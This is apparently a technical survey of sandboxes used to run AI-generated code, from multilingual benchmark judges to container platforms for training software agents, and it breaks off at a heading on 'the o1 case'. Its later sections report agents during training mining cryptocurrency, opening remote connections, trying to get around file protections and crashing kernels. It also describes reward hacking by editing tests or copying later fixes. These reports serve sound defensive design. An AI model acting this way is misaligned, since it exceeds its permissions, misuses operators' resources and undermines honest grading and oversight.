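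Even a simple test can change meaning when translated into another language. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, but in JavaScript it checks whether they are the same list in memory. A JavaScript test that kept `==` would therefore reject every correct answer that returns a list. Up to five problems per language had no translation, because they used data types that languages such as C++ and Rust could not easily express.

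MultiPL-E runs the answers in a container. For each language, a script of about 20 lines compiles the program if necessary, runs it with a time limit, checks whether it passes the tests and records the kind of failure. Cassano and colleagues checked whether the compilation step was unfair to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler rejects programs with inconsistent data types. They ran Codex's TypeScript answers without the type check and found no significant change in the pass rate, because the compiler had mostly rejected programs that would have failed anyway.

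Khan and colleagues built ExecEval, an execution system that supports 44 versions of compilers and interpreters across 11 languages. It uses problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, with an average of 50 tests each. It returns one of six verdicts familiar to contestants instead of a plain pass or fail: compilation error, runtime error, memory limit exceeded, time limit exceeded, wrong answer or passed. Researchers can therefore distinguish a wrong algorithm from a program that ran out of memory.

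*Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) describes MPLSandbox, which sends each program to a separate sandbox for its language and returns the compiler's messages to the model. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) includes a service that runs code in more than 30 languages inside Docker containers.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released a general-purpose version of the same idea. *FullStack Bench* (2024) contains 3,374 problems in 16 languages and 15,168 tests for them. It comes with an execution service, SandboxFusion, which supports 23 languages: Python, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Rust, Bash, Lua, R, Perl, D, Ruby, Scala, Julia, Kotlin, Swift, Racket, Verilog for designing chips, Lean for mathematical proofs, and CUDA for graphics processors. SandboxFusion also includes a web browser and large machine-learning libraries, which the older sandboxes lacked.

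### From source text to verdict

A program uses SandboxFusion by sending it a piece of code, the name of the language and any other input over HTTP. The reply contains whatever the code printed and its return code, a number that a program reports when it ends and that is 0 by convention if it succeeded. The calling program does not need its own instructions for compiling Rust or starting a Java program.

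In a complete evaluation, SandboxFusion extracts the code from the model's reply, which usually also contains explanation, and combines it with the tests. This may require splitting classes across several files in Java or changing the main function in other languages. The service then writes the result to disk, compiles it if the language requires it, runs it and records the output.

SandboxFusion judges the result in one of two ways. For most problems, including those in *FullStack Bench*, it runs the model's code and the tests as one program and checks the return code. For contest problems, it runs the model's code alone on the test input and compares the printed output with the expected output. The second method works in any language, because every language can read and print text.

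Comparing a program's output with a single expected answer can fail when a problem has more than one correct answer. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, for example, two correct programs may print different routes. Fu, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou estimate in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) that about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer. Each of these needs a checker, a small program that decides whether an answer is valid. They had a language model write checkers for 700 such problems, and counted a checker as valid if it gave a pass rate above 95% on 100 generated tests. On the first attempt 334 checkers met this standard, and after a second round of review and repair 426 did. Nearly 40% of the problems still had no checker that met the standard, so a correct answer to one of them could be marked wrong even if the sandbox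 worked properly.

Finally, the judge has to kill any process that is still running and delete the program's files. Otherwise, the next submission might fail because a port is in use or the disk is full, or it might be able to read an earlier submission's answer. *FullStack Bench* criticises MPLSandbox on this point because programs that share one of its language containers can interfere with one another.

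SandboxFusion separates programs with namespaces and control groups but does not filter their system calls. *FullStack Bench* justifies this by saying that the service is mainly used to evaluate code inside a company and so needs less security than a public one. The paper contrasts SandboxFusion with DifySandbox, which has finer controls based on seccomp but runs only Python and JavaScript. The paper's comparison lists MultiPL-E's security as "none", although Cassano and colleagues describe a container, apparently because it counts only protection added inside the container.

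### What changes with the language

Programming contest organisers faced many of these problems before AI researchers did. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) draws on years of technical work for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students in which an automatic judge runs code from contestants who may be trying to cheat.

Compilers are the most obvious complication. A finished C++ program can often run with only its input and a few system libraries. The compiler reads many more files, starts helper programs and writes new executables, so an operator may be tempted to let it read most of the disk. Mareš warns that the submitted program can obtain anything the compiler can read. Test answers must therefore stay out of both the compilation sandbox and the one that runs the program.

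Compilation also needs its own time, memory and disk limits, since a very short source file can keep a compiler busy almost indefinitely. This can happen by accident. *Grading Environment*, the technical notes for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), warns contestants that recent versions of the C++ compiler GCC may use excessive resources on ordinary-looking code that creates a large fixed-size list.

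The standard runtimes for Java and Microsoft's .NET languages start several threads (lines of execution that can run alongside each other in the same program) even when the programmer asks for none. A rule that allows only one thread works for a simple C++ program but stops these runtimes from working. However, allowing more threads exposes a ptrace sandbox to the race between check and use.

The Java runtime and the main JavaScript engines also translate frequently used parts of a program into machine code while it runs, which requires writing new instructions into memory and then executing them. Many security policies forbid this because attackers do it too. Under such a policy, the runtime may fail to start or fall back to a much slower mode.

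Memory limits cause more confusing failures. A runtime can reserve a large range of addresses when it starts and use little of it. Java's standard runtime, for example, normally reserves enough addresses for its main memory area to grow to a quarter of the machine's memory. A traditional Unix limit on address space counts the whole reservation, while a control group counts only the memory in use. A Java program can therefore exceed a 512-megabyte address-space limit as soon as it starts, but stay far below a control group limit of the same size. A control group's cap is also shared by all the processes in the group, so it stops a program that keeps creating small processes, which a limit on each process does not.

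Many packages run code when a package manager such as Python's pip or JavaScript's npm installs them, so preparing a program can itself involve running code. Rust's Cargo can compile and run a package's script every time it builds a project. Installation also needs network access and permission to write to library folders, neither of which the finished program needs. Most judges avoid these problems by installing a fixed set of libraries before any submission arrives.

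When versions conflict, SandboxFusion prefers the newer and more popular one, so it supports version 4 of Lean even though much published Lean code uses version 3. Correct code written for version 3 would fail. SandboxFusion offers a separate environment for programs that need older packages.

A time limit can apply to processor time or elapsed time. Processor time is the time a program spends running on a processor, added up across its threads. Elapsed time is the real time that passes between the program's start and finish. A Java program that keeps four threads busy for 0.4 seconds uses 1.6 seconds of processor time but only 0.4 seconds of elapsed time. A program that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time. A judge needs a limit on processor time to measure programs fairly and a limit on elapsed time to stop programs that hang.

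A runtime that takes 0.1 seconds to start adds 5 seconds in total if the judge restarts it for each of 50 tests. Programs running on the same machine also compete for the processor's fast cache memory and slow each other down, though Mareš puts the resulting noise at no more than a few tens of milliseconds in typical cases. The organisers of the 2025 Olympiad turned off the processor features that vary its speed or let two programs share a core. A laboratory that runs as many programs as possible on each server gets less consistent timings.

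### One task in three languages

Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The standard method fills in a table with a row for each letter of the first text and a column for each letter of the second. For two 5,000-letter texts, the table has 25 million cells. The program calculates each cell from three neighbours, so it can keep only the last two rows and use very little memory.

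A model writes this method correctly in C++, Java and Python. The judge compiles the C++ and Java versions in a separate, more permissive sandbox, then runs all three with the same limits: 1 second of processor time, 512 megabytes of address space and a single thread. At illustrative speeds of 4 nanoseconds per cell for C++ and 200 for Python, the C++ version finishes in 0.1 seconds and the Python version needs 5 seconds.

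| Language | What happens under the shared limits | Verdict | Limits that would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Finishes in 0.1 seconds | Passed | The shared limits |
| Java | Cannot reserve its memory or start its threads | Runtime error | Several threads; a cap on memory in use; an allowance for start-up |
| Python | Stops after 1 second, with a fifth of the table complete | Time limit exceeded | About 10 seconds of processor time |

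All three programs are correct, but the Java and Python ones fail. In reinforcement learning, the model would receive no reward for them and would learn to avoid those languages, or to avoid a method that works.

Raising every limit to suit the slowest language would let many wasteful programs pass in faster ones. Contest time limits are meant to reject such programs, but in 10 seconds the C++ program could calculate 2.5 billion cells, 100 times as many as the task requires. Memory limits have the same problem. A program that keeps the whole table needs about 100 megabytes in C++ and about a gigabyte in Python, because Python stores each number as a separate object.

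Many contests therefore give Python more time. Mareš notes that a time limit that is generous for C++ is still far too short for Python on Olympiad-level problems. But separate limits give contestants a reason to hide a compiled C++ program inside a Python one, and Mareš found no complete defence against this. A judge can reduce the risk by refusing to execute files that the program has written.

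### The judge in Klear-CodeTest

One way to handle these differences is to give each language its own list of permitted system calls. The Olympiad tried this and gave it up. Maggiolo, Mascellani and Wehrstedt (2014) explain in *CMS*, a report on the contest's grading system, that the list was hard to maintain because it depended on the processor type, the operating system and the language. From 2013 the contest used isolate, a sandbox that uses namespaces to limit what a program can reach instead of which calls it can make. Isolate also slowed programs down less.

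In 2025, Fu and colleagues went back to using lists but added namespaces around them. They were building a training collection of 27,965 contest problems, with an average of 86 tests each. They found the general-purpose Linux sandbox Firejail too slow and too likely to reject working programs, so they wrote a replacement called Judge.

Judge gives each program a new network namespace with no outside connection. It makes the main file system read-only, including the usual temporary folder, and leaves only the program's working folder writable. It limits processor time and memory, caps each file at 64 megabytes and allows 256 megabytes for the stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Then it drops its root privileges, an administrator's unrestricted rights, and switches to an ordinary user account. If the switch fails, Judge cancels the run.

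While the program runs, Judge uses ptrace to stop it at each system call and check the call against the list for the program's language. If the call is not on the list, the program is ended. Judge also detects excessive memory use and crashes such as division by zero, so that it can report the cause of a failure.

The list for C and C++ allows 78 system calls, and the one for Python allows 312, because the Python interpreter needs many more than a small compiled program does. Young and colleagues counted 319 system calls in 2019, so the Python list leaves nearly all of the kernel open, while the C and C++ list closes off most of it. For Python, most of the protection must therefore come from the network namespace, the read-only files and the loss of root privileges. A kernel bug would be almost as easy to reach from Python code as from an ordinary container.

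Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail on solutions from CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems. The first row below covers 8,234 problems with Python solutions and uses only the tests the contests published. The other rows use the wider collection, with more tests per problem.

| Test | Passed with Firejail | Passed with Judge | Time with Firejail | Time with Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
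| Published tests | 6,851 | 7,058 | 1,005.6 s | 901.8 s |
| 50 tests per problem | 6,302 | 6,389 | 18,299.4 s | 10,641.6 s |
| 100 tests per problem | 6,241 | 6,327 | 28,014.1 s | 15,514.1 s |

Judge took about 10% less time than Firejail in the first test and 45% less in the last. This is a little surprising because Judge uses ptrace, which interrupts a program often. But contest programs make few system calls after reading their input, and Firejail may take longer to set up each run. Fu and colleagues did not measure these causes separately.

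The pass counts matter more for training. Judge accepted 207 more solutions than Firejail in the first test, or 2.5% of the problems. If those solutions are correct, Firejail wrongly rejected them, and in training they would have received false rewards of zero. Both sandboxes rejected over 14% of the solutions, and some of these may also have been correct but hit an unsuitable limit or printed a different valid answer.

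Fu and colleagues compared the speed and compatibility of the two sandboxes but did not attack either one, so their results cannot show which is harder to escape. They also did not test Judge in reinforcement learning. They trained only with Firejail, the sandbox they wanted to replace, and varied the tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. It scored 57.3% after training with existing tests and 59.1% after training with the new tests.

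### Code interpreters in chat products

Chat products adopted much the same design. When a user asks ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet, the model can write a short Python program, run it in a hosted sandbox and use the output in its answer. OpenAI expects users to run whatever code they like there. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (2024) points out that the company's rules for rewarding people who report security flaws exclude code execution inside the sandbox, because it is "an intended product feature". To qualify for a reward, a researcher has to show that the code ran outside it.

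The main difference from a judge is that the sandbox survives between calls. A first program can load a spreadsheet, and a second can draw a chart from the data still in memory. According to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, the documentation for a similar service aimed at developers, a new sandbox starts in under a second and keeps its memory for up to 14 days. Each request or response can carry up to 100 megabytes of files. Users cannot install libraries, so Google supplies well over a hundred. Several of these are for fetching web pages, which they cannot do in the sandbox because it has no network access.

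An interpreter that keeps state between calls isolates each user's session from other users' sessions, whereas a judge isolates every program. Programs within a session can therefore affect each other, so a mistake in the first call can make the fifth go wrong. The sandbox is also not cleaned up until the session expires days later, so private data in an uploaded file stays there until then.

### Short programs, no network and no adversary

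These systems could be simple because their designers expected short programs whose files nobody would need afterwards. The hosted interpreters keep files for days, but they too run one short piece of code at a time.

These sandboxes were also designed for programs that do not need the network. Codex's sandbox and Judge both block network access entirely. SandboxFusion isolates the network too. *FullStack Bench* explains that this lets several programs use the same port number without colliding, and does not mention data theft.

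The designers of the later systems expected mistakes rather than attacks. Chen and colleagues did plan for malicious code, and their combination of gVisor and a firewall was stricter than the plain containers and namespaces that many of their successors used. Contest organisers had always expected some cheating, but SandboxFusion often runs the model's code and its tests as one program. Mareš calls this arrangement "a very poor security boundary" because each part can alter the other's memory. The weakness mattered little while researchers only measured models, but it matters more once training rewards a model for passing the tests.

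The assumption about length was the first to be dropped. Real software seldom consists of one function, and newer benchmarks such as *PolyCodeEval* (2026) extend multilingual testing from functions to repositories, the collections of files that make up a project.

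## Training agents on whole software projects, 2024 to 2026

One container image is enough to test answers to thousands of contest problems, because they all need the same compilers and libraries, but repairs to real software don't share a single setup. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2024, takes its tasks from projects on GitHub. Each task gives the agent an issue, which is a user's bug report or request, and a copy of the project from before the developers dealt with it. The agent must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files, and the benchmark runs the project's tests to check it. SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people checked by hand, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects.

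Each sandbox must therefore hold one project at one point in its history, with compatible versions of all the packages the project uses. The sandbox must also preserve the agent's work between commands. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Prime Intellect, describes training in which an agent could take up to 200 turns on a task. A database that the agent starts on turn 30 must still be running on turn 150. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found that containers had a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes and that at least one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

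### One rollout from build to reset

Before training starts, someone has to build each environment by choosing a version of the programming language, installing the packages, working out how to run the tests and saving the result as an image. This takes too long to do by hand for thousands of tasks, so DeepSeek has agents build environments on the same platform that later runs them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a similar process. One agent drafts tasks from more than 20,000 GitHub projects, another builds and tests an environment for each, and a third checks whether a superficial solution could pass the tests.

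A usable environment has to accept the reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers wrote. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon uses for training, which also checks that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed for two SWE-bench Verified tasks, so an agent would have earned the reward without changing any code.

Suppose the task is the date converter with the known bug. Amazon's training program requests a sandbox with the task's image, two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Kubernetes, a program that runs containers across a group of machines, chooses a machine, which downloads the image unless it already has a copy. Once a small helper program inside the container answers a health check, the agent can begin. The agent runs outside the sandbox and sends its commands to the helper. The helper keeps one command-line session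 open, so the current folder, settings and background processes carry over from one command to the next.

When the agent stops, the training program compares the project with the original to extract the patch. It then starts another container from the same image and applies the patch. It runs the official tests there, so packages the agent installed or processes it left running cannot affect the result. Finally, the training program deletes both containers and uses the reward to adjust the model.

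The settings of the grading container can still change the reward. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others. For 11 of these, blocking outgoing network traffic was enough to change the result. An unsuitable setting would therefore teach the model that a correct repair is wrong. Prime Intellect avoids a related error by excluding an attempt from training if its sandbox fails, instead of scoring it zero.

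### What a training run costs

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate the resources a small training run needs. The run had 1,600 tasks with 8 rollouts each, run 128 at a time, for a total of 100 rounds. With ordinary Docker containers and the paper's smallest model, a rollout took 367.33 seconds on average, including 88.86 seconds to prepare the sandbox. The table also uses the average image size in SWE-Gym, which has a separate 2.5-gigabyte image for each task, and the share of time that Amazon's sandboxes spent waiting for the model.

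| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,600 tasks × 8 | 12,800 |
| Storage, with one image per task | 1,600 × 2.5 GB | 4 TB |
| Preparation time, all sandboxes | 12,800 × 88.86 s | 316 hours |
| Preparation time added to the run | 100 rounds × 88.86 s | 2.5 hours |
| Total sandbox time | 12,800 × 367.33 s | 1,306 hours |
| Reserved processor time | 1,306 hours × 2 processors | 2,612 hours |
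| Of which idle | 74% to 91% | about 1,930 to 2,380 hours |

Preparation takes about a quarter of each rollout. The 2.5-hour figure is probably an underestimate, because a round cannot finish until its slowest sandbox does. *LEGO-RL* reports that setup takes little of a trial's time on average but occasionally far longer. Amazon reduces the delay by updating the model from finished rollouts while others are still running.

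Most of the reserved processor time goes unused because the sandbox sits idle while the model writes its next command. Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested. DeepSeek therefore allocates the same processors to many sandboxes. At its peak, one unit of the platform runs about 380,000 sandboxes on 30,000 processor cores, or roughly 13 per core. Prime Intellect also shares processors this way and aims for 256 sandboxes on each machine. Amazon instead reserves the full amount for every sandbox.

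Sharing memory is harder than sharing processors, because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and programs in memory. One type of Amazon machine has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. Sharing processors also makes timing less predictable. In DeepSeek's tests, background work that used half of a machine's capacity slowed a chess-playing agent by 45%. Giving the background work lower priority and keeping it from sharing a physical core with the agent cut the slowdown to 17%.

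### SWE-MiniSandbox replaces containers with private folders

Yuan and colleagues, at Peking University and the Chinese company Ant, wanted to avoid the large images and separate servers that containers usually need. Their system gives each task a private folder on the training machine.

For each task, the system first creates a Python virtual environment, a folder that holds one project's packages and relies on a shared installation of Python. It then installs the project, checks that the reference patch passes the tests, and packs the result into a compressed archive. A typical environment takes up about 100 megabytes.

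At the start of a rollout, the system creates a mount namespace, which gives the task its own view of the file system. It mounts the shared Python installation and some of the host's system folders, then unpacks the project and its packages into a private folder. It then uses chroot to make that folder the top of the file system. The agent gets a terminal session there and works much as it would in a container.

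Unpacking many archives at once can overload the disk. If the disk can handle B megabytes a second and the unpacking jobs use b₁, b₂ and so on up to b_C, the system keeps the number of jobs, C, low enough that

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_C ≤ B.

Yuan and colleagues set B to 2,000, so if each job used 100 megabytes a second, 20 could run at once and the others would wait.

Storage fell from 295 gigabytes to 13.5 (about 5% of the original) for SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 tasks whose images already share a lot of material, and from 605 gigabytes to 89 (about 15%) for SWE-bench Verified. Average preparation time fell from 88.86 seconds to 23.62, which would cut the 316 hours in the table to 84. Setting up the isolation took about a third of the remaining time, and copying files took nearly half.

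The advantage in speed depends on how heavily the machine is loaded. Yuan and colleagues measured average times over the first five training steps:

| Sandboxes at once | Training machines | Preparation, Docker | Preparation, SWE-MiniSandbox | Rollout, Docker | Rollout, SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 66.8 s | 11.2 s | 349.7 s | 227.9 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87.5 s | 20.1 s | 361.1 s | 235.6 s |
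| 256 | 1 | 123.8 s | 116.3 s | 430.8 s | 550.8 s |
| 256 | 2 | 113.7 s | 20.7 s | 415.7 s | 259.4 s |

When SWE-MiniSandbox ran 256 sandboxes on one machine, preparation was hardly faster than with Docker, and the whole rollout took 28% longer. The Docker containers had their own server, while SWE-MiniSandbox shared one machine's resources with the training program. Adding a second machine restored SWE-MiniSandbox's advantage.

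#### Training results

To compare the two systems, Yuan and colleagues had a larger model solve 5,000 tasks in each. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the solutions, then trained these models further with reinforcement learning in the same kind of sandbox. They also applied reinforcement learning to an existing 7-billion-parameter coding agent. All the scores came from the official container-based tests of SWE-bench Verified.

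Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's score from 5.2% to 8.6% with Docker and from 5.8% to 9.2% with SWE-MiniSandbox. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 7.8% to 12.4% with Docker and from 7.0% to 11.8% with SWE-MiniSandbox. The existing agent started at 13.4% and reached 16.4% with Docker and 16.8% with SWE-MiniSandbox. Each model's two final scores differ by only two or three tasks out of 500, so the two systems trained models about equally well.

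SWE-MiniSandbox was less reliable as a grader for the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues graded patches from two models in both SWE-MiniSandbox and the official containers. SWE-MiniSandbox accepted 7 patches from one model and 11 from the other that the containers rejected, and it rejected none that the containers accepted. All the errors were wrongful acceptances because the team had removed some tests that failed for technical reasons and had counted nine troublesome tasks as passed. In training, such exceptions would reward incorrect patches.

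#### What it gives up

The abstract of *SWE-MiniSandbox* describes the method as scalable "without sacrificing isolation". Later in the paper, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that its isolation boundary is lighter than that of a full container or a virtual machine, making the method less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code.

The system does not create control groups, so one runaway test could use up the machine's memory or processor time and slow or stop the other tasks. All the sandboxes share the host's kernel, and chroot is a weak barrier against a process with administrator rights. The host folders connected to the sandboxes include the administrator's home folder and the device-file folder, so an operator would have to keep anything sensitive out of them. The tasks also share one Python installation, so an agent that could write to it could affect every other attempt.

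DeepSeek runs agents' code in sandboxes on a separate network from its training servers. SWE-MiniSandbox saves money by running the code on the training machine, so a program that escaped its sandbox would already be on the same machine as the model and the software that computes the model's rewards.

The system works only on Linux, cannot safely test device drivers or other kernel changes, and supports complicated networks less well than Docker. Its cached environments are for Python. For training, the team kept only the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 of the 50,000. Yuan and colleagues recommend containers for tasks that need stronger isolation or more of the operating system.

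### One general environment for every task

A laboratory can also save storage by starting every task from the same basic image. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLM-in-Sandbox, which uses a single 1.1-gigabyte Docker image containing Ubuntu, Python and common scientific libraries. The model can run commands, edit files and declare that it has finished. It also has internet access, so it can install any other software it needs. In one chemistry task, a model installed Java and a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures.

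Cheng and colleagues tested whether access to a computer helps models with work other than programming. They gave seven models problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, reading long documents and following detailed instructions, with and without the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, improved most, with its mathematics score rising from 26.0% to 41.5%. GPT-5's score on the same problems rose from 87.8% to 97.9%.

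The sandbox sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, and the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics. Qwen3-4B averaged 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the others, but used the computer's main functions much less often.

Reinforcement learning in the sandbox corrected much of this. Cheng and colleagues put background documents in files and rewarded the model for correctly answering questions about them. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 53.3% in mathematics with the sandbox, and its average number of turns fell to 7.0.

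The training improved software repair much less. Qwen3-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.2% to 12.8%, the same score it reached after training on the same material without a sandbox. When Cheng and colleagues trained it on software tasks instead, it reached 17.4%. A general environment can teach a model to use a computer, but these results give little reason to think it can replace prepared projects for training software agents.

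Running the containers took few resources. Each used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of a large server's memory. Commands took less than 4% of the total time. But the design replaces stored packages with repeated downloads. Without a local copy of the packages, the 12,800 rollouts in the earlier example would transfer 1.28 terabytes if each downloaded 100 megabytes. A new release of a package could also change a task halfway through training. And because the containers need internet access, they can't use the simplest protection, blocking the network.

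Cheng and colleagues put the storage for SWE-bench Verified at 257 gigabytes, while *SWE-MiniSandbox* puts it at 605. One figure may count compressed images and the other unpacked ones. Measured against the lower figure, SWE-MiniSandbox would use about 35% of the usual storage for that benchmark instead of 15%.

### The model developers' own systems

Companies that train larger models have mostly kept separate images and built systems to deliver them quickly. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), on a coding model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes sandboxes that each serve one task and are then destroyed. Alibaba's ROCK platform gives every task its own sandbox and network rules. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou, describes containers with a different image for each collection of tasks.

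| Source | Isolation | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi-Dev* | Containers | Over 10,000 at once; over 25,000 images |
| *INTELLECT-3* | gVisor | Over 4,000 at once for short programs; over 20,000 images of projects |
| *Let It Flow* | A separate sandbox and network rules for each task | Tens of thousands at once |
| *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | Containers | Tens of thousands at once |
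| Huang and colleagues | Containers inside virtual machines; Firecracker microVMs | About 380,000 at once in one unit |
| Yan and colleagues | Ordinary containers | 11,858 at once; 3.1 million in two weeks |
| *InfiX-V1* | A microVM for each task | Over 100,000 in total |

The developers use different kinds of isolation, and some have changed their approach. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that at first relied only on gVisor.

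At this scale, the software that manages the sandboxes can become slower than the sandboxes. Prime Intellect first sent every command through the central server of Kubernetes, which checks and records each request. With thousands of sandboxes, a command that should have taken milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds. At that speed, an agent that used all 200 turns would have waited more than eight minutes. Prime Intellect fixed this by sending commands directly to the sandboxes.

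Requests for new sandboxes also arrive in bursts. Amazon's service received an average of 1.8 a second during one set of training runs, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Yan and colleagues limit how fast their service passes requests to Kubernetes, because bursts had stalled the assignment of network addresses even when machines were free. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, half the sandboxes were ready after 116 seconds and all after 308.

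#### Storing and loading images

In one week, DeepSeek's containers and microVMs used more than 130 terabytes of environments, far more than one machine can hold. Keeping popular images on each machine doesn't help much, because a typical container image serves only three sandboxes in a job. But programs read only a small part of each image, ranging in DeepSeek's samples from 4.2% for JavaScript projects to 13.3% for Go.

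DeepSeek therefore starts a container before its image has arrived and fetches each part from shared storage when a program needs it. Huang and colleagues compared this with downloading full images by starting 8,192 containers on 10 machines. Loading on demand finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the machines. Full downloads took more than an hour. Prime Intellect also loads images on demand. Amazon decided against it because every machine would need extra software.

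DeepSeek also divides each environment into layers. The operating system and language tools form the bottom layer, the project and its packages go above it, and frequently updated agent tools go on top. The kernel combines these read-only layers into what looks like one file system and puts the agent's changes in a separate writable layer. When a tool changes, DeepSeek rebuilds only one layer, whereas a single combined image for each project could require rebuilding every project's image. DeepSeek had 102,171 container project layers in use during the week it studied.

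SWE-MiniSandbox unpacks the same archive for every sandbox, a step that layers also avoid. In another DeepSeek test on the same 10-machine cluster, tasks took 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked its own archive and 45 minutes with shared layers. Yuan and colleagues name a layered file system as a possible improvement to their design.

### Saving, branching and replacing environments

A snapshot saves the state of a sandbox so that it can be restored later. A disk snapshot saves the sandbox's files, and if it uses layers, it needs to store only the files that have changed. DeepSeek's environment-building agents take a snapshot when a project is ready, and the platform can then create new sandboxes from that snapshot. Before saving it, the platform removes leftover data so that the builder's reference answers are not available to the agent that later works there.

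A disk snapshot does not include running programs. If the date converter's tests need a database, someone has to restart it after restoring the files. A full snapshot of a microVM also saves memory and processor state, so the database can continue where it stopped. DeepSeek uses these snapshots when a more urgent job takes over the graphics processors during training. It saves each microVM, shuts it down to free its memory, and restores it when the next command arrives. For containers, it freezes the processes and moves their memory to disk.

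Restoring the same snapshot several times creates branches. If an agent has spent ten minutes finding the cause of the date bug, a training program could save the sandbox's state and start eight sandboxes from it, so that a different repair can be tried in each without repeating the earlier work. Each branch needs storage only for its own changes. But a full copy also duplicates passwords in memory and the state of random-number generators, which programs may need to be unique. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything outside the sandbox, such as a message the agent has already sent.

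If a used sandbox is cleaned instead of replaced, changes from one attempt can affect the next. Git, the program that records a project's history, can restore the project's files and delete new ones. But if the agent has altered an installed package outside the project folder so that the date tests pass, Git would restore the original bug and leave the altered package. The next attempt could then pass without fixing the bug.

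Cleaning a container for reuse works only if the operator knows everything that may have changed. Amazon's service records the project, installed packages, system and home folders, settings, time zone and processes of the grading containers it reuses, and deletes any container in which it cannot restore them. It uses each container at most eight times and retires any whose verdict contradicts an earlier result. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the service checks only what it has recorded. Replacement is safer because a new sandbox from an unchanged image doesn't need such a list, and Amazon uses a fresh grading container by default.

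A system that replaces containers must also delete the old ones reliably. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 containers started even though the training program had stopped waiting for them, and Kubernetes removed them only when the test ended. The service now remains responsible for every container it requests, even if the caller cancels.

### What lightweight isolation assumes about the model

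The results from *SWE-MiniSandbox* suggest that lightweight isolation is enough for training, because models learn equally well with it. Amazon's experience shows that ordinary containers can support millions of rollouts. Most training tasks involve routine work on public code, and a damaged sandbox is easy to replace.

These results do not show that the sandboxes can contain a program that tries to escape. Yuan and colleagues compared scores, speed and storage, but did not attack their system. Their models were also small and solved fewer than 17% of the benchmark's tasks. The case for lightweight isolation therefore assumes that the model will make mistakes but won't try to escape.

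*Let It Flow* gives a strong reason to doubt this assumption. Alibaba's firewall detected traffic from the company's training servers that included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error. But the alerts coincided with particular rollouts, and the team found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands that caused the traffic. It had used graphics processors for mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, although neither was part of any task.

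The controls on outgoing traffic failed in that case. Replacing containers with microVMs would have done little without stricter network rules, because a separate kernel would not have stopped an ordinary outgoing connection or a mining program that used hardware already available to the agent.

DeepSeek's experience is a better argument for a stronger kernel boundary. One of its agents tried to get around controls on protected files and damaged the file system badly enough to shut it down. Another agent ran attack commands inside its own container instead of on the intended target and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so the kernel they share is separate from the physical machine's.

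Escape attempts also become more likely as the number of rollouts grows, so their absence in a small project is weak evidence that a large one will have none. If one in 100,000 rollouts included a serious attempt to escape, a run of 12,800 would probably have none. One DeepSeek unit, with about 3 million sandboxes a day, would have about 30 every day if each sandbox held one rollout.

Amazon chose ordinary containers partly for practical reasons. MicroVMs would have required physical servers or virtual machines inside virtual machines, and gVisor only partly supported the network filter that the service uses. The agents' code runs with administrator rights inside its container, without a seccomp filter, and shares a kernel with other workloads. Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The failures they found were simpler than a kernel attack. In one check,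 an unrelated container could run commands in the sandboxes, and in another, all six sandboxes marked as having no internet access could reach the internet. They have since added access tokens and made the service refuse that label unless it also installs the network rules.

Lightweight isolation is reasonable for a small model working on ordinary Python projects, if the machine holds nothing else of value and outgoing traffic is blocked separately. SWE-MiniSandbox's own experiments met only some of these conditions, because the sandboxes shared a machine with the training program. For more capable models or larger runs, DeepSeek's arrangement keeps most of the convenience of containers and adds a boundary that doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

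## Protecting the grader from the agent it scores

An agent can hack its reward without leaving its sandbox. If it cannot find the bug in the date converter, it may be able to copy the developers' fix from a later version in the project's history, or edit the test to accept the wrong date. Neither action harms the host or exposes anyone's data. In training, the sandbox must therefore also keep the answer and the grader out of the agent's reach.

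### The o1 case

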